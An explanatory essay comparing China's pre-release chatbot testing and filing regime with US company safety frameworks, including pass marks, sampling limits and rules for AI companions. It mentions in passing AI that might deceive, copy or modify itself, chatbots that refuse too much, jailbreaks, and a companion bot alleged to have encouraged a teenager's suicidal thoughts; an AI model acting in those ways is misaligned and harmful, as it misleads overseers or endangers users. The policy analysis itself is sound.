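# State rules and company safety programmes for AI: what each catches and what each misses

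## Two ways of making AI safer: rules from the state and programmes inside companies

Governments and companies both try to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. Governments write rules, check whether firms follow them and punish those that do not. Companies test their own models, build safeguards into them and sometimes hold a model back. Every country with an AI industry has some of both, but the mix varies. China and the United States, whose companies build most of the strongest models, have leaned in opposite directions.

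Before offering a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company must test it against criteria from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. It must then file its algorithm, model and safety assessment with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. Xiaotong Sun notes in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026) that local regulators have acted against services that skipped the filing.

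No federal law in the United States sets up a gate of this kind. Developers of frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, have largely built their own. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In April 2026 one developer, Anthropic, chose on its own to restrict access to its new model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House began to explore government review of such models only afterwards, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and the order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

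### Regulatory style

A country's regulatory style is its habitual way of making and enforcing rules, including who writes them, how detailed they are, how quickly they are made and how officials hold firms to them. In *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), David Vogel compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States and found that the American rules were more detailed. *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?* (Kagan 1988), a review of the book, sets out the contrast. American law fixed emission levels, abatement technologies and deadlines for the whole country, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day. Britain passed short, broadly worded statutes and left inspectors to work out limits for each source, mostly in private, and the inspectors hardly ever prosecuted. American firms fought the rules in the courts and in Congress, while British firms mostly went along with them. In scores of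 interviews, Vogel did not meet one British executive who could recall an unreasonable demand.

Vogel also compared how well the two countries had reduced pollution and found no clear winner. He explains this partly by the fact that American officials could not enforce their strictest rules to the letter. They granted extensions and exemptions, and so moved towards the sort of compromise the British had started with. The comparison is rough, since the Americans had concentrated on car exhaust and the British on conserving green belts. Still, it is a reason to be wary of judging how much harm rules prevent by how strict they are.

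Richardson, in *Policy Styles in Western Europe* (1982, reissued in 2014), had instead asked whether a government anticipates problems or reacts to them, and how it deals with the other parties to a decision. For AI, the usual starting point is now a typology by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who calls the American regime market-driven, the Chinese regime state-driven and the European Union (EU) regime rights-driven. American law leaves most decisions to firms, the Chinese state steers firms towards its own goals, and the EU starts from the fundamental rights of individuals. Sun finds, in a University of Turku post, that all three regimes still broadly fitted these descriptions between 2025 and early 2026.

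The same post reports an objection from Wenlong Li, who argues that such types miss the disputes within each country, the gap between a legal text and its enforcement, and the way industry and regulation shape each other. Plenty of evidence supports this. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes how mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks all help draft China's rules over repeated rounds, even though the rules look like commands from the centre. In the United States, nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025 while the White House was trying to rein them in. In June 2026, as CSIS records, the supposedly market-driven federal government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.

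National styles also change. Vogel later argued that the United States had regulated business risks far more stringently than Europe before 1990 and far less aggressively since, as The Regulatory Review's *When It Comes to Regulation, Europe is the New United States* reports. Richardson (2018) also sees a shift in Britain, from consensus towards imposition. Paul Cairney recalls in *Policy Styles and Policy-Making* (2018) that the 1982 volume aimed partly to show how far countries' reputations differed from what their policymakers did. A national style is a reasonable first guess about how a government will act, but it needs to be checked in each case.

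### Four kinds of rule

Regulatory style describes a country, so a different vocabulary helps when describing a single rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A government can intervene when the firm plans, when it acts, or when its actions produce results, some of which harm other people.

A prescriptive rule specifies what a firm must do or build and leaves it little choice of method. Coglianese and Lazer call this type of rule technology-based. A motorway speed limit is an everyday example, because it sets a maximum speed and drivers need not work out for themselves what is safe.

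A performance-based rule specifies the result that must be achieved. For example, car brakes must pass a stopping test, but the manufacturer can choose how to make them pass.

A management-based rule requires a firm to write its own plan for controlling a risk and, usually, to follow it. US government inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect microbes, so in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of processing and picks the points at which it can control those hazards. It sets a limit for each point, writes down in advance what it will do if a reading passes that limit, monitors the points, and keeps records. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the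 plant does not need approval before it starts.

Enforced self-regulation adds state approval to the rules a company writes for itself. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), and *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), now the usual reference, reworked the idea. Under the 1982 scheme, a coal company, for example, would write safety rules to fit its own mines, and a public agency would approve them or send them back as too weak. Once the rules were approved, breaking them would be an offence. The company would pay for its own inspectors. If management overruled them, the head of compliance would have to tell the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime.

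Braithwaite wanted inspectors inside companies because they could inspect more often and use methods that officials could not. At the Australian subsidiary of one American drug company, headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with warning. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them, which no government inspector had the legal power to do. But Braithwaite also warned that companies may be more capable than the state of policing themselves without being more willing, and this applies just as well to AI companies. If action is voluntary, they will stop the violations that cost them money and some that cost them nothing, but will commonly ignore advice that goes much further.

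### When each kind works

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, and on how alike the firms in an industry are, both from site to site and over time. If measurement is cheap, as with a meter on a chimney, a performance-based rule will usually work at the lowest cost, since each firm finds its own way to comply. If the firms all run much the same equipment and keep it for years, the government can afford to find out what works and prescribe it. When the harm is hard to measure and every plant is different, the firms know much more than the regulator, and making them plan may be the best way to use that knowledge.

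The argument assumes that officials can tell a good plan from a bad one and can make firms carry it out. If they cannot, firms will drop whatever is expensive. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals shows how loose such a rule can be. It requires companies to plan for using fewer of these chemicals, but they do not have to follow the plan and can keep it secret.

Management-based strategies have had some encouraging results. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite studies in which toxic air pollution fell in states with planning laws and foodborne illness declined after HACCP was introduced. But in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the gains unlikely to be large or dependable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese, who co-wrote both assessments,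 is a leading advocate of the method.

AI seems to be one of the awkward industries, as Coglianese and Crum argue. A general-purpose model drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, its makers alter it every few months, and no regulator can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong. Coglianese and Crum accept other kinds of rule where the task is narrow. An AI braking system can take the same test as any other brakes, and a law might well require a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. For everything else they prefer a "leash", which requires the firm to keep looking for risks and dealing with them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) puts nearly all Western regulation of AI up to that point, voluntary or mandatory, in this management-based category.

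The fullest attempt to settle the question for the most capable models is that of Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*. They replace the separate types with a single scale of detail. At one end is the speed limit, at the other an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". Specific rules are easier to obey and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and invite box-ticking, or outright gaming of the kind Volkswagen practised on diesel emissions tests. Broad principles last longer and push firms to invent better safeguards, at the price of uncertainty and expensive case-by-case enforcement. (The single scale has a weakness. A management-based rule can be very exact about the steps of planning and silent on what the plan should contain, so it has no obvious place on it.)

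For any given requirement, Schuett and colleagues ask how well experts understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the firms' interests match the public's. In 2024 the answers for frontier AI were mostly discouraging, so they advised governments to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, and to tighten them into rules as good practice emerged. Some duties could be specific from the start, such as a developer's duty to report certain facts about a model.

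Their advice had two further parts. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers apply the principles, perhaps with officials working permanently in company offices, and governments should urgently build up expertise. The proposal depends on both because it assumes that developers' commercial interests push them to spend too little on safety, and a broad principle that nobody checks would leave that spending decision to the developers. Schuett and colleagues say they do not know whether poor incentives are a reason for tighter or looser rules, since firms may abuse the freedom that principles give them but may equally well game the rules.

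The paper lists seven assumptions and says that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. One was that regulators had little expertise and little access to information, which has begun to change. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release, though all were voluntary. China wrote detailed tests before best practice had settled, so its experience offers some evidence on whether early rules become as outdated as the theory predicts.

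### Who writes the rule, how detailed it is, and when it applies

Who sets a rule, how detailed it is and when it applies can vary independently. Arguments about state rules and company programmes tend to treat the three as linked, as if state rules were always detailed and applied at launch, while company policies were always vague and covered everything else.

It matters who writes the rules, because the writers have interests of their own. Armour and Skeel trace differences between British and American takeover rules to the people who made them. In Britain the financial industry regulated itself, and the rules came to serve institutional investors. In the United States judges made much of the law, and it favoured managers. AI developers who write their own frameworks are probably swayed by their interests too.

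Both state rules and company programmes can be broad or precise. A legislature can require only that a model be "safe and secure", while a company can bind itself to a precise capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A requirement also usually becomes more exact as it moves from statute to regulation to technical standard.

Timing also matters, and it gets less attention than it should. A model goes through roughly four stages. In training, the developer adjusts the model's internal parameters, or weights, using large amounts of data. In internal use, the developer's staff run the finished or half-finished model for testing, research and other work, sometimes for months and sometimes with access to tools and the internet. At release, outsiders get the model either as an online service, which the company can still change or withdraw,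 or as open weights, which anyone can download and the company cannot take back. In public use, people apply the model to purposes the developer never tested for.

A check at one of these stages catches little of what happens at the others. An examination before launch cannot prevent an accident during the developer's own tests, and it will miss a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that somebody invents a month later. Laws often don't cover the early stages. Chun and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company framework can cover those stages if the company wants it to. So when a state rule misses something, the reason may be the stage at which it applies, in which case a more detailed rule at the same stage would have missed it too.

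### Six questions for each case

Between 2023 and December 2026 both approaches met enough real trouble to allow a comparison, provided that each case faces the same questions.

Who acted, on what sign, and how many days after it? The actor may have been a regulator, a court, the developer or an outside researcher, and was not always the one with the formal duty to act. The sign may have been a failed test, a complaint, a news report or a death. The count should start when someone able to act had the evidence. Companies often learn of a problem well before the public does, so counting from the first press report will make their response look faster than it was.

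It is harder to find out what a rule or programme missed than what it caught, because a miss enters the record only if somebody later finds it and is free to publish it. A country with few independent testers, or a company that keeps its incidents to itself, will look safer than it is. A developer that publishes its failures will also look worse than a rival that does not.

Evaluating a safety measure includes weighing its drawbacks. A delayed launch costs the company money and may deprive users of something they needed. Filing takes up officials' and engineers' time, and a model that refuses too much leaves legitimate questions unanswered. Coglianese and Lazer caution in a footnote that a rule can achieve everything regulators wanted and still cost more than the harm it prevents.

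## China's tests and filing for chatbots before release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023. The CAC and six other government bodies adopted the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the Chinese public on 31 August. The compliance researcher Collin Hogue-Spears counts it among the first consumer generative AI services that any government had approved.

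| Date | Event | Days since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| 11 April 2023 | CAC publishes its draft | 132 |
| 10 July 2023 | Seven government bodies adopt the Interim Measures | 222 |
| 15 August 2023 | The Interim Measures take effect | 258 |
| 31 August 2023 | Baidu opens Ernie Bot to the public | 274 |
| 11 October 2023 | TC260 publishes a first draft of the tests | 315 |
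| 29 February 2024 | TC260 publishes the final tests | 456 |
| 1 November 2025 | A national standard based on them takes effect | 1,067 |

The CAC acted without waiting for an accident, when a foreign product arrived that could write fluently about almost anything, including subjects the Chinese state censors. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), he describes the rule's main aim as keeping publicly available models within China's controls on online content. Much of what the tests catch and miss follows from that aim.

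### Which services must file

The Interim Measures cover anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content, whether through an app or a programming interface. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company can therefore train a model and let its staff use it for months before it has any obligation to the CAC under this rule. Once it decides to launch, it must also account for its training data, so the check at release covers some of the model's development.

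Every public service must obey the rules on content. Article 17 demands a safety assessment and a filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice takes in the usual chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reports that officials seem to read the phrase broadly and may apply it to some products meant only for businesses. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024.)

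Zilan Qian's *China's AI Landscape* analyses more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025. It says the system does not cover AI that companies use internally, non-public research such as military work, or services that Chinese companies run abroad.

### From self-assessment to launch

China has two filings. The older one dates from its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which required companies to submit basic information within ten working days of starting a service. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this filing is largely a formality. Officials then added a second, much harder filing for public generative AI, but had written down little of its procedure. One of the lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

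A company first carries out the safety assessment, either itself or through an outside firm. It marks each provision of TC260's test document as met, not met or not applicable, and gives evidence. If it uses a different safeguard from the one in the document, it can try to prove that its own works equally well. When the company assesses itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal side.

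The report goes to the authorities with the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the company's own test questions. The company also sets up test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can try the model. If officials do not like the answers, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again, until they are satisfied. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies for this work. Officials do not publish their questions, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that controlling content is the top priority.

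Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service that deploys an existing one. An app that only calls a filed model through a programming interface can register with the local cyberspace office instead.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, cites lawyers who observed that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which makes the filing a licence in effect. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. One lawyer said that a company cannot fail, since it can always adjust the model and resubmit, but some may repeat this cycle for a long time.

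After launch, the provider must monitor what its service produces and accept complaints. If the provider finds illegal output, it must stop that output, retrain the model and report the incident. Officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. After an important update, the provider must repeat the safety assessment in-house.

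Developers seldom file again, however. Qian found that the registry tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and updates mostly don't appear. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest official notice of completed filings, lists 133 new services for September and October 2026 and only one amended filing. Developers replace their models every few months, so people are soon using a different version from the one officials tested.

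### The pass marks

The test scores come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024); the Interim Measures contain none. Nearly all the scores reappear in the national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to subvert state power to pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright, and seven are harms to other people, including to their health, reputation and privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for sensitive services such as medical advice.

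To test a model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random and counts the answers that contain none of the 31 risks.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
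| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The company must also reject any source of training data, such as a website, if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". The national standard is slightly stricter on training data than the 2024 document because it requires a separate sample for each type of data, such as text or images.

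The test in the last row of the table requires the company to show that its model does not refuse too many questions. Without it, a model that declined every question would get full marks, since a refusal contains none of the risks. The test questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

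A weakness of the 90 percent mark is that it is an average over all 31 risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum of 20 about endangering someone's health, a model could give harmful answers to all 20 and lose only about one percentage point. The company also writes the questions and may mark the answers itself, so much depends on how thoroughly officials test the model.

### What a sample of 1,000 questions can find

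If a model does something dangerous at random once in every 10,000 prompts, the test's 1,000 prompts have about a 9.5 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Asking all 2,000 questions in a minimum-sized bank would raise the chance to 18 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take about 30,000 prompts.

Even if the behaviour does turn up once, the model still scores 99.9 percent. It would pass with 100 such answers.

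The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* reports that China had more than 700 million generative AI users by June 2026. If each of them sent one prompt a day to models with this fault, it would occur 70,000 times a day.

The calculation treats test questions as ordinary prompts, but companies write them to provoke bad answers. The test should therefore find a fault the companies anticipated far more often than 9.5 percent of the time. But the whole question bank may miss a fault that depends on a trigger nobody thought of, such as a new jailbreak.

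The sample is large enough to detect common faults. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error around a score of 90 percent is about two percentage points, and a model that gives unacceptable answers 15 percent of the time would almost never pass. The test suits frequent, foreseeable faults that a reader can recognise in a single answer, such as slurs, pornography and banned political statements.

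Averaging over single answers does not suit dangers where one failure is enough. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will rephrase the request until something works, and the average hardly measures what the model can do for such a determined user. Harm can also build up over weeks of talking to an AI companion, without a single bad answer to count. A model that acts through software tools can do damage while everything it writes looks innocent.

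In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, conclude that China's checks mainly address harmful content and security, and address catastrophic risks to a lesser degree. They recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers keep frontier safety frameworks. Hogue-Spears, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that the filing system could include tests for dangerous capabilities without any new legal theory, once someone writes the standards. That seems right, since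 officials already get access to models before launch and can hold them back. But a capability test at filing would still come after the company had trained the model and used it internally, while the proposed safety frameworks would apply earlier.

### How the rules came so quickly

The CAC already had much of the system it needed when chatbots arrived. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) traces two earlier rules to their origins. The CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and adopted it with other agencies four months later. A rule on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media, took ten months from draft to adoption, and the agencies signed it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The first rule created the algorithm registry and the second expanded it, so the CAC could later extend it to chatbots with a single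 article of regulation.

The process began years before the first draft. The worries behind the two earlier rules went back to 2017, when the news app Toutiao was using an algorithm to choose stories, a choice the Communist Party wanted to make itself. Face-swapping videos later alarmed the public. Officials commissioned studies and tried stopgap measures for several years before they drafted anything general.

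People outside the government helped shape the rules. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps pushed their riders into danger, and within a year the draft rules on algorithms included provisions on work schedules. Technology companies persuaded officials to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes", which sounded sinister.

Chinese officials call their method *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules one after another, reuse the tools from earlier ones and leave the details to technical standards. The chatbot rule had been in force for 57 days when TC260 published the *Draft for Feedback* (2023) of its test document, and for 198 days when it published the final version. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped write both versions, and DeepSeek joined for the second. Their involvement no doubt made the tests more practical, but it also gave the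 companies a say in how hard the tests would be.

Zhang Linghan (2026) defends this approach in *Progressive AI regulation*, published in the state-run China Daily, arguing that regulators do better to step in when an application causes concern than to regulate AI in the abstract. The defence comes from close to the process, as the name Zhang Linghan also appears among the drafters of both test documents.

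Schuett and colleagues had warned that detailed rules written early would go out of date. The Chinese tests have partly avoided this, because companies must refresh their blocked keywords every week and their test questions every month. The 2025 standard also added requirements on hidden backdoors and on models that run on a phone. But the form of the test has aged. It still checks answers to questions, with the same sample sizes and pass marks as in 2024, although many models now carry out long tasks by themselves.

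### What officials learned, and how far companies can rely on them

Sheehan writes that the CAC's staff had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. They learned a good deal from years of designing tests and going over the results with engineers, and he believes enforcement has become smoother and more reasonable as a result.

Other evidence partly supports this. In 2024, lawyers said the procedure kept changing, and one said the CAC was struggling with the number of applications. That August, the head of the CAC promised to streamline the filing and cut its cost to companies. Yearly filings have grown a lot since then. But Qian's figure of two to five months, from records that run to late 2025, suggests that officials have become better at handling many cases but not necessarily much quicker with each one.

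Angela Zhang sees Chinese regulation as less orderly. In *High Wire*, a book about the big technology companies, she describes it as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. In an interview with Project Syndicate, which The Strategist republished as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she says policy repeatedly loosens and tightens. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* gives her main example. Alibaba and Tencent grew with little interference until 2020, when regulators suddenly turned strict and antitrust penalties followed. The government later relaxed again.

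China regulated AI loosely at first too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", a time of great ambition and minimal regulation. Angela Zhang saw the government's approach to generative AI as another loose phase, and a risky one. According to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, top policymakers may recognise the harm only when it is too late to reverse it.

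Sheehan and Angela Zhang are partly describing different things, since written rules can build up gradually while the state's willingness to use its powers changes suddenly. So far the filing system has developed much as Sheehan describes, without a sudden halt, but the state has acted abruptly outside it. Hogue-Spears reports that in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its completed purchase of the AI start-up Manus, worth roughly $2 billion. A filing number allows a company to operate now but gives it no assurance about what the state will want from it next year.

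### Costs and results

The most visible drawback was delay. Some companies waited several months for an answer after the rule took effect, according to Sheehan, while others read the requirements and moved to industrial uses of AI. It is hard to say how many made that move. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that only about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch anything.

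By contrast, Hogue-Spears argues that detailed requirements made launches faster. Engineers who know exactly what evidence officials want can collect it while they build the model, whereas an American company has to work out for itself what each state's law means. The argument makes sense for later launches but cannot explain its leading example, Ernie Bot, because Baidu launched that chatbot 41 days before TC260 published even a draft of the tests.

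The number of filings has grown. Hogue-Spears gives 64 services for 2023 and 238 for 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) adds 446 for 2025, bringing the total to 748. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 apps registered because they run on someone else's filed model.

These figures show only that many services get through the filing process. Standard tests may have helped raise the number, but so did demand, and Qian found a clear surge in the months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many models officials sent back, or why.

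There is more evidence of what the filing process missed. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly newsletter, reports that in the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI, officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information by July 2026. Three months later, filed services and registered apps together totalled only 2,200, so most of the 14,000 products are very unlikely to have gone through the process. Some may not have needed to file. Still, services that never go through the process seem to be a larger problem for the CAC than services that pass the test and later break the rules.

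The rules also censor what users can learn from the models. TC260's 2024 document bans training on information that China blocks, and providers must check what users type in order to steer the model towards "positive" content. Providers also need a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and moral risks. The limit on refusals has a subtler effect, because a model that must respond to questions about China's political system without producing anything forbidden will tend to give the approved answer.

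All this is evidence of what the state demands, but the registry does not record how far a given model complies. The best, though indirect, indication of compliance is that companies retrain their models until officials are satisfied with the answers. By all accounts, officials care most about content.

### Did regulation hold China back?

Opponents of AI regulation in Washington often say that it would hand the lead to China. President Trump gave this reason in May 2026 when he called off an executive order on testing new models, hours before he was due to sign it. (He signed a weaker version in June.)

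Sheehan replies that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules for four years, and that it largely caught up with the United States over that time. When the Interim Measures took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind the American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. By early 2025 DeepSeek was good enough to cut the value of American technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars.

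He adds that regulation did not cause the catch-up. He thinks money, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy, and that China had plenty of researchers and some very capable large companies. But if those factors matter so much more, China's catching up doesn't show that the rules did little to slow it down. It might have caught up sooner without them, but there is no way to know. Its record is still evidence against the stronger claim that a country which makes companies pass a test before release is bound to fall behind.

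The filing system may also have burdened the leading developers less than Sheehan's description suggests. It does not cover research, and it delays new services but rarely new versions of existing ones. DeepSeek could move from V3 to R1 under a single entry. The wait therefore mainly affected first launches, and so newcomers. If every new model had needed two to five months of review, the rules would have slowed developers much more, and China's progress under them would be stronger evidence for Sheehan's case.

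Angela Zhang argues that the Interim Measures offer the public little protection and serve to inform and coordinate the industry, so she would dispute that China regulates AI heavily. In a 2023 article, she expected regulation to help Chinese AI firms in the short term, but warned that neglecting citizens' interests could eventually damage growth and entrench the largest companies. She and Sheehan can both be right, because the rules require a lot of paperwork and political testing but do little for people harmed by a chatbot.

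Sheehan wrote in June 2026 that American companies had regained some of their lead, thanks to more capital and computing power. That summer Hogue-Spears noted that no Chinese laboratory had released a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, although Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the top in coding. China's filing rules had changed little during this time, so they are unlikely to be the main reason the gap first narrowed and then widened.

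## Rules for AI companions in China and the United States

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a lasting character, such as a boyfriend, an older sister or a dead parent, and remembers what its user has told it. In February 2024 a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, an American companion service. His mother sued the company and Google that October, alleging that he had become deeply attached to the character and that it had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled early in 2026, so no court decided what part the chatbot had played. By then other families had sued over general-purpose chatbots, including the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. They say that ChatGPT played a role in his suicide.

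China had no case as well known as these, but its policy circles often cited the one against Character.AI (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). When the CAC published draft rules on companions, an official at a government research academy cited that lawsuit and Italy's penalties against Replika, another companion app, as part of the justification (summarised in Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*).

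In 2025 a Chinese research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors, and more than a fifth of them preferred chatting with AI alone to speaking with other people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). In another Chinese survey late that year, 12.6 percent of young respondents thought of AI as a close friend and 6.1 percent as a virtual partner, Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec z miłością do chatbota?* reports. Attachment is evidently common, but the surveys do not show how often it does harm, or whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

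China could also build on existing rules. It limited how long minors could play video games and required mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The 2023 chatbot rule vaguely called for combating addiction, but nobody followed up. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body added dependence on human-like AI to its list of risks, and the draft came three months later.

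### What the Chinese Measures require

The CAC published the draft Interim Measures on human-like interaction services on 27 December 2025, fourteen months after the Florida lawsuit. It issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July, 200 days after the draft. The 2023 chatbot rule took effect 126 days after its draft.

The Measures cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public in mainland China "continuous emotional interaction". They exempt customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* gives a full translation.

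Some duties are specific. Providers must remind users how long they have been chatting whenever they pass two hours without a break. If a user asks to leave, by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly, so a character may not plead with the user to stay. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent before offering other companions to a child under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors that lets guardians block particular characters and limit spending.

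Users must supply details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register. If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must respond with soothing words and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

China's rules also prohibit providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships. These bans protect adults as well as children. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that American law has no equivalent for adults.

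A provider must assess its own service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches a companion or changes one substantially. It must do so again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The Measures set no pass mark like the one TC260 wrote for chatbots, and the provincial offices review the reports on paper once a year. App stores must verify the assessment and filing, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Just Security notes that the assessment covers eight areas, including crisis response and the time people spend on the service, but not emotional dependence. A company could therefore complete its report without measuring dependence, the main harm the Measures are supposed to prevent.

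China's fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined RMB 10,000 to 100,000, and up to RMB 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000. The Shanghai company MiniMax earned $18.75 million from its companion app Xingye and the overseas version, Talkie, in the first three quarters of 2025, according to prospectus figures in Beijing Daily's *"AI陪伴"新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). At that rate, the two apps earn the equivalent of the maximum fine in less than half a day. Companies have much more reason to fear the other penalties, which include a halt to new registrations, suspension of the service and removal from app stores.

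### What changed between draft and final text

The draft would have applied to any human-like AI that engaged in "emotional interaction", which could have included nearly every chatbot in China. The final text applies only if the interaction is continuous, and it lists exempt services.

The draft also required a human operator to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide or self-harm. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user had thought private might make things worse. Singer and Sheehan, who report this objection, add that the duty would have been hard to organise. A service with millions of users would need trained staff at all hours and software that could tell a real intention from a song lyric or role-play. The final Measures drop the takeover and leave the provider to choose "necessary intervention measures".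 They keep the duty to contact someone close to the user, which is risky if that person is part of the trouble.

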